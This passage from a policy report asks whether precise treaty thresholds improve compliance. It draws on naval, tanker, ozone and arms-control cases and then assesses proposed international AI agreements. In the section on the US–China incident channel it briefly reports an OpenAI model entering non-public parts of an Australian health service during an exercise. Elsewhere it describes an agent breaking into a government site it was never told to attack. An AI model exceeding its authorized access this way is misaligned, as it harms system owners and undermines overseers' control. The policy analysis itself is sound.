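States can also dispute which purposes the convention permits. It allows toxic chemicals for "law enforcement", a term it does not define. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 hostages died, mostly from the gas. Russia regarded the operation as law enforcement, and other parties brought no formal case against Russia. The parties did not settle the question until 2021, when they voted, over the objections of Russia and several others, that spraying such drugs into the air is not a permitted form of law enforcement.

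## Do precise thresholds lead to better compliance?

If vague wording were the main reason states evade their duties, exact limits should lead to much better compliance. Treaties on warships, oil tankers and ozone-depleting chemicals all set exact limits, but compliance varied widely.

### The 10,000-ton cruiser

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington to end a race to build battleships. The treaty capped each navy's total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers. It set no total for smaller warships but limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924).

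Tonnage is a complicated measurement, as the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018) points out, so the parties needed a common standard. They chose "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition, food and stores aboard, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. They also specified a ton of 2,240 pounds.

Navies then built up to the limit. Most British light cruisers of the First World War had displaced around 5,000 tons or less, but the new cruisers displaced about 10,000 tons and carried 8-inch guns, because no admiral wanted to face a rival's cruiser in a smaller ship. *Treaty Cruisers* (1931), published by the U.S. Naval Institute, called the new ships abnormal, worse than smaller cruisers at defending the battle fleet against torpedo attacks and no better at scouting. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) quotes the historian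 Stephen Roskill's judgement that the conference "ensured a substantial increase in the size and armament" of this class. Costlow, a former Pentagon official, is sceptical of arms control in general, but the tonnage and guns of the new cruisers support this claim.

Navies could lawfully build up to the limit, and the definition of displacement let them build ships that were heavier still. Fuel did not count, so a cruiser with a treaty displacement of 10,000 tons could weigh 13,000 or 14,000 at sea. Designers could also surround a hull with fuel tanks to absorb the blast of a torpedo, and the liquid in them did not count toward the limit. Ammunition did count, but only the amount that a navy "intended" to carry in war, which other governments could not verify.

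The US Navy interpreted the treaty more boldly for its carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. The treaty allowed each party two carriers of up to 33,000 tons. Another clause let parties add 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack when they rebuilt existing ships. The Navy applied this clause to the two carriers, which it was converting from unfinished battlecruisers, and listed each at 33,000 tons although it displaced about 36,000. This interpretation was arguable but strained, because the clause covered rebuilding and the original ships had never been completed.

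Other governments simply gave false figures.

| Cruisers | Limit or declared weight (tons) | Actual standard displacement (tons) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensacola class (United States) | 10,000 | 9,100 | 9% under |
| Zara class (Italy) | 10,000 | 11,326 to 11,712 | 13 to 17% over |
| Mogami class (Japan) | 8,500 | about 11,000 | about 29% over |

Some of this could be honest error, because naval architects have to estimate a ship's weight before it is built, and the American ships came out 900 tons too light. But a 17 per cent error in a navy's own favour is hard to explain as a miscalculation. Japan had an extra motive to understate the weight of the Mogamis, because a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, had capped the total tonnage of cruisers. By understating four ships by 2,500 tons each, Japan hid 10,000 tons, more than the declared weight of a fifth ship.

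The other parties had little chance of noticing. The Washington treaty obliged governments to report the displacement of new battleships and carriers, but not of cruisers for their own navies, and it gave nobody a right to inspect. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of arms treaties between the world wars, found no sign that the negotiators of any naval treaty had considered a control agency. They apparently relied on naval attachés, officers posted to embassies abroad.

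An attaché on the quay could hardly have seen that the *Gorizia*, the heaviest of the Zaras, was overweight. The ship was about 180 metres long and 20 metres wide, so its extra 1,700 tons would have made it float only about 60 centimetres lower. Its fuel and reserve water could change its depth in the water by about a metre, so the attaché could not have told an overweight ship from a well-fuelled one without knowing how full the tanks were.

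Yet governments largely kept the treaty's rules on battleships. They scrapped ships under construction and, with a few agreed exceptions, laid down no new ones for about a decade. A battleship takes years to build in a large shipyard, so a foreign attaché could count new ones without knowing their weight. The same five governments had signed both rules, and both were exact, but only the battleship rule was easy to check from outside. Cost also mattered, since none of the governments wanted to pay for a battleship race.

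### Oil that nobody could measure

A better comparison comes from oil tankers. After unloading, tanker crews used to fill some of the empty cargo tanks with seawater to keep the ship stable, and they washed out others. The water picked up the oil clinging to the tank walls, a few tenths of one per cent of the cargo, and the crews pumped the mixture into the sea before the next loading.

From 1954, governments tried to set numerical limits on how much oil ships could discharge at sea. Under amendments agreed in 1969, a tanker could release oil only when it was more than 50 miles from land. It could release no more than 60 litres per mile travelled, and no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity over the whole voyage. A tanker that carried 150,000 tonnes could therefore release up to 10 tonnes. If 0.3 per cent of the cargo had stuck to its tanks, the crew had 450 tonnes to deal with.

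The limits were precise, but they applied to discharges made at night and far from shore. A pilot who spotted a slick could not tell whether the ship ahead of it was releasing 50 litres a mile or 500. The drafters had anticipated this problem. A tanker that kept within the 1/15,000 limit should still have oily residue on board when it reached the next loading port, so spotless tanks were evidence of a breach. But most loading ports belonged to oil exporters, which had little reason to delay a customer's ship to inspect its tanks, since the dumping seldom reached their own coasts.

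In the 1970s governments added rules about equipment. Large new crude tankers had to have segregated ballast tanks, which hold only seawater, and machinery for washing the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water. Most large existing tankers had to install one or the other.

Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, compared compliance with the discharge limits and the equipment rules. Both regulated the same countries over the same period, and both gave shipping companies strong financial reasons to cheat. Compliance with the equipment rules was "dramatically higher". By 1991, more than nine in ten large tankers carried the equipment required for their age. There is no equally good figure for the discharge limits because crews violated them unseen, but indirect evidence pointed to widespread violation.

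The equipment rules worked because breaking them required other companies' help and left lasting evidence. An owner who wanted to leave out the ballast tanks needed a shipyard to build an illegal tanker, a classification society (a company that certifies ships) to approve it and an insurer to cover it. The tanks would then be missing every time the ship entered a port, and port authorities could detain it. A few days' detention costs an owner far more than the small and unlikely fine for an oil slick. In a companion article, Mitchell (1994) argues that this arrangement coerced compliance by preventing most violations, so it did not depend on catching offenders afterwards.

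The rise in oil prices after 1973 does not explain why owners installed ballast tanks, which take up space that could carry cargo, though it could explain why they bought washing equipment, which recovers oil they can sell.

Both rules were precise, so precision alone doesn't explain the difference in compliance. If anything, the discharge limit was closer to the actual harm, which is oil in the sea. The equipment was only a proxy, since a crew can leave a washing system switched off. Governments got better compliance by regulating the equipment because an inspector could see it.

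### A banned molecule

The Montreal Protocol names each chemical it controls. Its parties agreed to end production of CFC-11, a gas once common in refrigerators and insulating foam, by 2010 (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*). Richer countries had stopped earlier. From 2010 the permitted amount was zero, with a few exemptions. CFC-11 is a single molecule, so nobody can dispute whether a sample is CFC-11.

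Factories broke the ban anyway. In 2018, scientists announced that measurements at remote stations showed emissions had begun to rise after 2012, when they should have kept falling as old foam and refrigerators leaked less each year. To find the source, they used data from two stations downwind of China, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, and computer models that traced the polluted air's path backwards. *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, the scientists' own account in Dialogue Earth, reports that eastern China emitted around 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from Shandong, Hebei and the provinces around them. It attributes at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise to this increase. Nobody has firmly located the source of the rest, partly because few stations are placed to detect it.

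The emissions soon fell. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Western and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the region emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, less than the 7,200 tonnes a year it emitted in 2008–2012. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000, which is close to the earlier average. *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)*, by the American environmental group NRDC, reports that the decline began shortly after scientists raised the alarm and that foam makers had probably been using illegally produced CFC-11.

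The ban's precision helped here. If the Protocol had forbidden only "significant" production of CFC-11, Chinese officials could have replied that 7,000 tonnes was small next to global emissions of roughly 70,000, most of it from products that other countries had made legally decades before. A limit of zero ruled that argument out. The offenders were also private firms, so Beijing could close factories without admitting that it had violated the Protocol itself. Russia would have found that harder over the ruthenium cloud, because the suspected plant was state-owned.

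But atmospheric scientists, rather than the ban's precise terms, revealed the breach. They used instruments that the Protocol did not require, and it took them about six years. In that time the illegal producers may have added 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes to the stock of CFC-11 in foam and other products, which will leak out over the coming decades. The range is wide because monitoring stations measure emissions, not the production that the Protocol limits.

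Critics now focus mostly on the Protocol's exemptions. Its definition of "production" leaves out any amount that a factory uses up entirely as feedstock, the raw material for another chemical, but in practice some of it leaks. If a company makes 100,000 tonnes of a banned substance as feedstock and 3 per cent escapes (both figures are invented), 3,000 tonnes reach the atmosphere while its counted production is zero. In 2023 Luke Western and colleagues reported in *Global Increase of Ozone-Depleting Chlorofluorocarbons from 2010 to 2020* that atmospheric levels of five CFCs had risen over the decade, and they suspected that some came from the manufacture of other chemicals, which the Protocol permits. Like the exclusion of fuel from a cruiser's weight, the exclusion of feedstock made the rule more workable but left out part of what it was meant to control.

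### What studies of many treaties have found

Researchers who compare treaties statistically have often studied who joins, because members are easier to count than violations. *Is There a "Depth versus Participation" Dilemma in International Cooperation?* (Thomas Bernauer, Anna Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) compared more than 200 global environmental treaties by how specific their obligations were and by features such as monitoring, dispute settlement and financial help. Treaties with more specific obligations attracted fewer members. Monitoring and enforcement clauses did not reduce membership, and financial help increased it.

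So exact duties may do more than inspections to make governments comply, but this may only be because most environmental treaties have weak inspectors.

Compliance is harder to study, because a breach that nobody detects looks like compliance. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's 1968 study concluded that the signatories appeared to have honoured the Washington and London naval treaties, but the true weights of the Italian and Japanese cruisers contradict this. The study also found too little evidence to show that Germany had built oversized battleships in breach of a 1935 pact with Britain, although the *Bismarck*, which Germany had declared at 35,000 tons, displaced about 41,000. Naval Gazing (2019) argues that critics judge the naval treaties too harshly, but acknowledges that there was extensive cheating.

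The same study found that treaties with elaborate inspections seemed to have more violations than treaties with no inspections. Part of the reason must be that inspectors find violations. The study favored another explanation, that the victors of the First World War had imposed the most inspected treaties on the losers, who felt little duty to obey.

The Treaty of Versailles supports them up to a point. It set exact ceilings on Germany's forces, and Allied commissions had broad powers to inspect, but Germany evaded the limits for years. The commissions and attachés measured the evasions with what the study calls remarkable accuracy, but they had no power to correct them. The main sanction was to occupy German territory. Some Allied governments, particularly Britain's, thought this too drastic for the offences and increasingly let them pass. The limits failed, even though they were exact and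 the breaches were visible, because the Allies did not want to use that sanction.

The best evidence that wording changes behaviour comes from a study of a non-binding text. In *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (2016), Katerina Linos and Tom Pegram studied the Paris Principles of 1991, which describe how a country should set up a national human rights body. Some principles are firm and others are flexible, meaning vague or full of options. Linos and Pegram checked 22 safeguards in 107 countries. Democracies and authoritarian governments both followed the firm terms closely, but authoritarian governments ignored the flexible ones or put less effort into them. In these data, mentioning a safeguard in flexible language had about as little effect on authoritarian governments as leaving it out.

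This is a striking result for a text with no sanctions. But a human rights body's safeguards are mostly written into a public law, so anyone can read whether its members have fixed terms or whether it has its own budget. The study therefore shows what firm wording does when others can easily check the outcome, but it isn't evidence of whether firm wording would have restrained a navy that was building a cruiser in secret.

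### Rules and standards in experiments

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides who gets which wording, but few use treaties. Canfil's study of legal professionals is an exception, though it tested how lawyers read a text rather than how governments act.

*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (2011), by Christopher Agoglia, Timothy Doupnik and George Tsakumis, reports two experiments in which experienced preparers of company accounts decided how to report a lease. A company usually looks healthier if it can keep a lease off its balance sheet. American rules at the time set precise thresholds for this. Under one of them, a lease had to go on the balance sheet if it covered at least 75 per cent of the asset's useful life, so a lease covering 74 per cent did not trigger that rule. Preparers given a precise standard were more likely to keep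 the lease off the balance sheet than those given a less precise one.

The "drive slowly" sign illustrates the same effect, which also helps to explain the 10,000-ton cruisers. But auditors check company accounts, and most treaty duties have no equivalent check, so the advantage of vague wording is probably smaller in agreements between states.

In *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance* (2018), Christos Boussalis, Yuval Feldman and Henry Smith asked people to edit a document and varied whether the instructions were general or detailed, whether they appealed to good faith, and whether they threatened monitoring. Detailed instructions led to better editing. The editors had little to gain from misreading their instructions and mostly needed to know what to do.

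The two results are compatible if precision helps people who want to comply see what to do, and helps people who want to get around a rule see how far they can go. Chayes and Chayes, who think most states mean to comply, would expect the first effect to dominate in treaties, but the cruisers are an example of the second. Neither experiment involved governments, whose decisions pass through ministries and lawyers, so we don't know how large either effect is among states.

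### Why compliant treaties may be precise

Even a perfect count of violations would not show whether precise thresholds improve compliance, because states choose the wording. They may write exact rules where they already expect to comply and vague ones where they don't.

A hypothetical example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose that 50 treaties require something easy and 50 require something hard. States comply with 90 per cent of the easy treaties and 50 per cent of the hard ones, whatever the wording. Negotiators write precise terms into 40 of the easy treaties but only 10 of the hard ones. Compliance will be 82 per cent for the precise treaties and 58 per cent for the vague ones. Comparing the two groups would show a gap of 24 percentage points, even though precision had no effect on compliance.

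Real negotiators do behave somewhat like this. Costlow quotes Katō Tomosaburō, the Japanese navy minister who negotiated at Washington, as saying "there was no chance of building" the large fleet Japan had planned, so he wanted to scrap it when he got the chance. Japan then accepted an exact limit on battleships that it could not have afforded to exceed by much. The limit may have mattered, but much of Japan's early compliance would have happened without it.

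Selection can also work the other way. Rivals who distrust each other may insist on exact numbers because they expect cheating, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear tests. Precise treaties would then have worse compliance records than vague ones, and a simple comparison would make precision look harmful.

Researchers have disagreed about a similar problem, which is whether accepting a treaty obligation changes what countries do. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter, members promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons had found that countries that accepted this obligation complied at high rates. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein used a method meant to account for hidden reasons for joining and concluded that the promise itself had little effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied by comparing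 similar countries that had and had not accepted the obligation, and they again found an effect. A raw correlation between precise wording and compliance therefore deserves little trust, since careful researchers could disagree about whether the promise mattered at all.

The Paris Principles partly avoid this problem. Linos and Pegram chose them because states had had almost no opportunity to water down the controversial parts, so firm wording was not simply a sign that a task was easy. The tanker comparison holds the countries and the period constant, but the two rules may still differ in ways other than precision. Governments adopted the equipment rules after years of disappointment with the discharge limits and may have designed them with more care.

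### Precision apart from observability

Precise thresholds do little to improve compliance when nobody can see the regulated activity. The discharge limits were exact, but crews ignored them at sea. The earlier formula for the expected penalty for crossing a threshold predicts this.

It is harder to say how much precision adds once others can see what a state is doing. The Paris Principles suggest that it adds a lot for governments that would rather not comply. Japan's whaling also suggests this, since an undefined exemption protected it even though other states could see it. The CFC-11 case is consistent with this too, although we cannot know what would have happened under a vaguer treaty. In such cases, precision seems to settle whether the conduct counts as a breach. It does not ensure that anyone acts on the breach, as the Versailles inspectors found.

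A drafter who has to choose should therefore probably regulate something visible, even if it tracks the danger less closely, and set an exact number for it. The equipment rules for tankers did this. But states may comply fully with the proxy while the danger grows somewhere else, and drafters have to watch for that. After 1922, the navies that could no longer build battleships put their money into cruisers, submarines and destroyers.

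## What thresholds do proposed international AI agreements use?

Proposals for international agreements on frontier AI fall roughly into two groups. Some researchers have drafted treaties with numerical limits on training compute, which inspectors could in principle check. Campaigners and heads of government have mostly used terms such as "superintelligence", "red lines" and "capability thresholds", and left the definitions for later. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI "incidents", but neither has published a definition of the term.

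### Draft treaties that limit training compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most exact proposal, a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead. It was published in November 2025 by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers fear that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The paper defines artificial superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Inspectors could not apply that definition in a data centre, so the draft uses training compute as a proxy.

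The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could do smaller runs without either. The ban would have covered some existing models, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using current AI, but developers could not train new models on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute produces dangerous abilities, and they think setting it too high would do far more damage than setting it too low.

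The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip sustained 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly half its rated speed, 16 chips would reach 10²² FLOP in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach 10²⁴. A group that stayed within the chip limit could therefore escape monitoring fairly easily but would struggle to train a banned model.

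To enforce these limits, intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Governments would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would also need continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring devices.

The restrictions on research are much less exact. They cover research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and inspectors would enforce them partly through interviews. An engineer who finds a way to train the same model with half the compute may only want a cheaper chatbot, but her method would also let others build a more capable model within the 10²⁴ limit. Scher and colleagues describe the restrictions as narrow, but someone would have to decide where ordinary engineering ends and restricted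 research begins. The draft still needs these restrictions because better algorithms would steadily weaken the compute limit.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification. Scher and colleagues want a small council so it can change the rules quickly. If each founder had a veto, though, either could block a finding against itself, as either side could under the ABM Treaty. The draft partly allows for this by supporting each country's own efforts to monitor the other.

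*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a looser arrangement, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in which crossing a compute threshold triggers oversight rather than a ban. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and how the company is run. Several countries have set up AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study and test AI. An international network of these institutes could then pause development if it judged the risks "unacceptable".

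So the institutes would use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine, then stop those they judged "unacceptable". This is reasonable, since compute is easier to measure than danger. In Kaplow's terms, "unacceptable" is a standard, and unlike most treaty standards it would come with an adjudicator. But an American company would have to accept a pause ordered by a network that included foreign governments' institutes, and the word "unacceptable" would give the company little basis for predicting or contesting the decision.

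The treaty would also need a standard of proof. Scholefield and colleagues review two approaches. Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether it could help non-experts make a bioweapon. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". If a test is inconclusive, training continues under Righetti's approach and stops under Miotti and Wasil's, even if both use the same threshold.

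The international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare all measure compute in FLOP, but their first thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold difference. For example, MIRI's draft would ban a new model that needed 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as gpt-oss-120B did. A treaty proposed by Tolga Bilge would allow only a joint international laboratory to train it. The model would fall below both the compute limit suggested by the campaign group PauseAI and the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold that the EU's AI Act uses to identify models with "systemic risk". However, PauseAI would also regulate models expected to be more capable than GPT-4. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only the main training run or to include the compute that developers use to improve and run a model afterwards.

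### Proposals that leave the threshold to others

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal from September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable" red lines, meaning AI behaviours or uses that an agreement would prohibit outright. "Clear" and "verifiable" are criteria for a good definition, and the campaigners left governments to write the definition itself. Governments had not agreed on any global red lines by late November 2026.

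A month after that appeal, campaigners published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and tens of thousands of people signed it. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed "safely and controllably", along with "strong public buy-in". Neither condition is defined. If 70 per cent of AI researchers thought it was safe to proceed, some governments would call that a broad consensus and others would not. It is also unclear which countries' publics would have to agree. A petition can leave such questions open, and probably gains signatures by doing so, but a treaty has to answer them. Scher and colleagues present their draft as one way of turning the statement into enforceable rules.

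Heads of government made a more cautious proposal on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but not the United States or China. The leaders ask companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing models, and governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

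The leaders do not name a capability or a test for the threshold. This matters less than it would in a ban, because crossing the threshold only triggers a meeting. They may also expect the new institution to define the thresholds as part of setting standards. But they do not specify whether the institution could declare a threshold crossed alone or only with the agreement of the developer's home country. If agreement were required, that country would be judging its own case, as Russia did over the ruthenium cloud.

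| Proposal | What it limits or triggers | Is the threshold defined? | How is it measured? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | Bans large training runs and restricts some research | Yes for compute (10²⁴ FLOP), only loosely for research | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews | Executive Council and technical body |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Requires oversight, then allows a pause | Oversight starts at a compute threshold, but "unacceptable" risk is a judgement | Training compute, then audits | Network of AI safety institutes |
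| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Bans some AI behaviours and uses | No | Not specified, but must be "verifiable" | Governments would negotiate |
| Superintelligence statement | Bans developing superintelligence | No | Not specified | Not specified |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Convenes states | No | Not specified | Possibly a new institution |
| US–China incident channel | Lets one government warn the other | No | Not specified | Presumably the government giving the warning |

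### National prohibitions mostly target uses

National laws offer negotiators few ready-made definitions of a dangerous capability. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU. They excluded the United States and China to focus on places without a frontier developer. The prohibitions they found concern how people use AI systems nearly four times as often as what the systems can do.

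A country that bans using AI to help make a bioweapon can act when its police find someone doing it. Banning the release of any model that can give such help would let the country act before anyone misused the model, but officials would need a test for that ability. Schwab and colleagues observe that under bans on uses, "enforcement waits on harm". Like the general-purpose criterion, bans on uses are also poorly suited to harm that nobody intends, such as when an AI agent breaks into a government website that its developer never told it to attack.

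Only 22 per cent of the provisions in the study are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI. The definitions appear mostly in guidance and strategy documents, where precision has the fewest consequences.

This looks like the pattern in which governments are precise when precision demands little of them, but there is a more innocent explanation. Four in five of the public bodies involved received their mandates before general-purpose AI became an issue, and many reporting duties come from older rules for other industries. These governments also can't license a company in California or Hangzhou, so the rule they can most easily enforce is a ban on what people do with AI within their borders. The study is a working paper with data up to 30 July 2026, and its count of provisions weights minor and major rules equally. Still, it found no jurisdiction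 outside the EU that legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

### The US–China incident channel

American and Chinese leaders agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported the first round in September, as Xi Jinping visited Washington. Donald Trump did not expect the summit to produce any limits. He said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

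The summit did produce a small agreement. The leaders decided to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", in the Chinese foreign ministry's words, and set up a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November.

The US and Chinese governments use different names for the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. The Chinese foreign ministry still used "AI" in its account of the summit. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that the ministry said it respected Trump's use of the new term and "attaches importance"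 to it.

Trump's usage makes "superintelligence" ambiguous as well as vague. Scher and colleagues use the word for a future system far more capable than people, while the White House uses it for more or less any advanced AI, including models already on sale. A treaty that banned "developing superintelligence" could prohibit something that does not yet exist or shut down an industry, depending on which meaning applied. Even if drafters chose the first meaning, they would still have to say how much more capable than people a system must be.

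The lack of a definition for "incident" is the more urgent gap. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 10 November that the US and China would be able to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about what qualifies as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether "incident" covers a stolen model, a break-in using AI or a market crash.

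The American and Chinese governments could disagree about how serious an incident is. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. If the server had been Chinese, an American official could have called the intrusion minor because no personal data had leaked. A Chinese official could have answered that an American model inside a government computer is always serious, and might have suspected a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche warned of this kind of misunderstanding in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He supports the channel but thinks the two countries need shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

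The missing definition of "serious" matters more if the governments have a duty to use the channel. If they must warn each other, the undefined term gives either government an excuse not to. If the channel only lets officials call each other, a vague term may be better, since nobody should have to check a definition before making an urgent call. The public statements do not make clear whether the governments have a duty to warn each other.

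### What followed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The most specific result came from Bessent in a television interview the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he first said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then described the agreement as covering only a "major military operation".

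These are very different rules. If an AI system on a patrol boat selects and fires at one small drone, it has made a military decision, but few people would call the shot a major operation. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation in advance or would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. China's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems.

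Xi had accepted a narrower and clearer rule in November 2024, when he and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It is rarely unclear whether an action counts as using a nuclear weapon, but many operations would be borderline cases of "major," and each government would decide which of its own operations counted.

Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. In an NBC interview about the trip, he said guardrails were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that he and Xi had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece. The two are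 due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia.

Neither country has yet accepted a duty clear enough to evade, so none of this is evasion. The risk is that the two could come to understand "incident" and "major" differently and discover the difference during a crisis.

### Three positions on definitions

Supporters of defining thresholds before signing think rivals need defined thresholds most. Scher and colleagues assume that the United States and China will not trust each other, so each must be able to check the other's conduct, and inspectors need a written limit to check it against. They also think political will could arrive suddenly, and want governments to have a text ready when it does. They expect a pause to fail unless it covers everyone. They estimate that an American pause alone would provide about six months before the nearest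 Chinese company caught up, and that a US–China pause without global enforcement would provide perhaps a couple of years.

Countries that agree to a numerical threshold must make real sacrifices from the start. Scher and colleagues admit that their limits would mean forgoing useful technology and giving up the American lead, and that inspections could expose secrets. They also accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet. Bernauer and colleagues found that environmental treaties with more specific obligations attract fewer members, which suggests that a strict AI agreement would have trouble gaining political support.

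The leaders who signed the Call for Control would start with institutions. They also want countries in every region to have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. Starting there makes sense because a government without its own experts could hardly judge whether a proposed threshold was too high or too low. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues have proposed a framework convention along similar lines. As Scholefield and colleagues summarize it, the convention would send models above a "tolerable" level of risk to an international laboratory and forbid those with "unacceptable" risk until adequate controls exist. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thinks US–China cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

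A framework is easier to join, and it would give countries without frontier developers a say in decisions that affect them. But the parties to the climate convention took 18 years to quantify "dangerous", and some governments used the delay to avoid discussing limits. Governments with large AI companies would have a similar reason to keep "capability thresholds" undefined after joining.

The Trump administration rejects global rules. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, which he called "almost completely good". He has argued that regulation would slow American companies and help China take the lead. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. One serious argument for this position is that if Washington cannot monitor Chinese data centres, a limit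 may hold back only the United States, where journalists, courts and whistleblowers expose violations. A sharper definition would not fix that. But the argument applies only to limits that nobody can verify, and the compute proposals would track chips to address this problem.

Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and says this cannot wait until 2027. At the summit where Trump attacked global regulation, Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate so that AI always stays under human control, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports. Xi's proposal sounds more open to rules than Trump's position, but "human control" is as undefined as anything in the American statements.

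Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, so a treaty that neither country joined would limit few of them. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. For now, the agreement most likely to need a definition is therefore the incident channel. For example, an American official who learns that a model has broken into a Chinese network will have to decide whether the break-in is "serious" enough to report.

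## Can an AI capability be measured well enough to bind a state?

Suppose two governments agree to ban any AI model "able to carry out long research tasks without human help". They might have good reason to, since a model that could do its developer's research would speed up the arrival of more capable models. But their inspectors would not know which tasks count as research, how long a task must be to count as "long", or how often a model must succeed to be "able". To write an operational definition, the governments would have to choose tasks, decide how hard testers should try to draw out the ability, score the results, set a cut-off and state the measurement error.

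### Choosing the tasks

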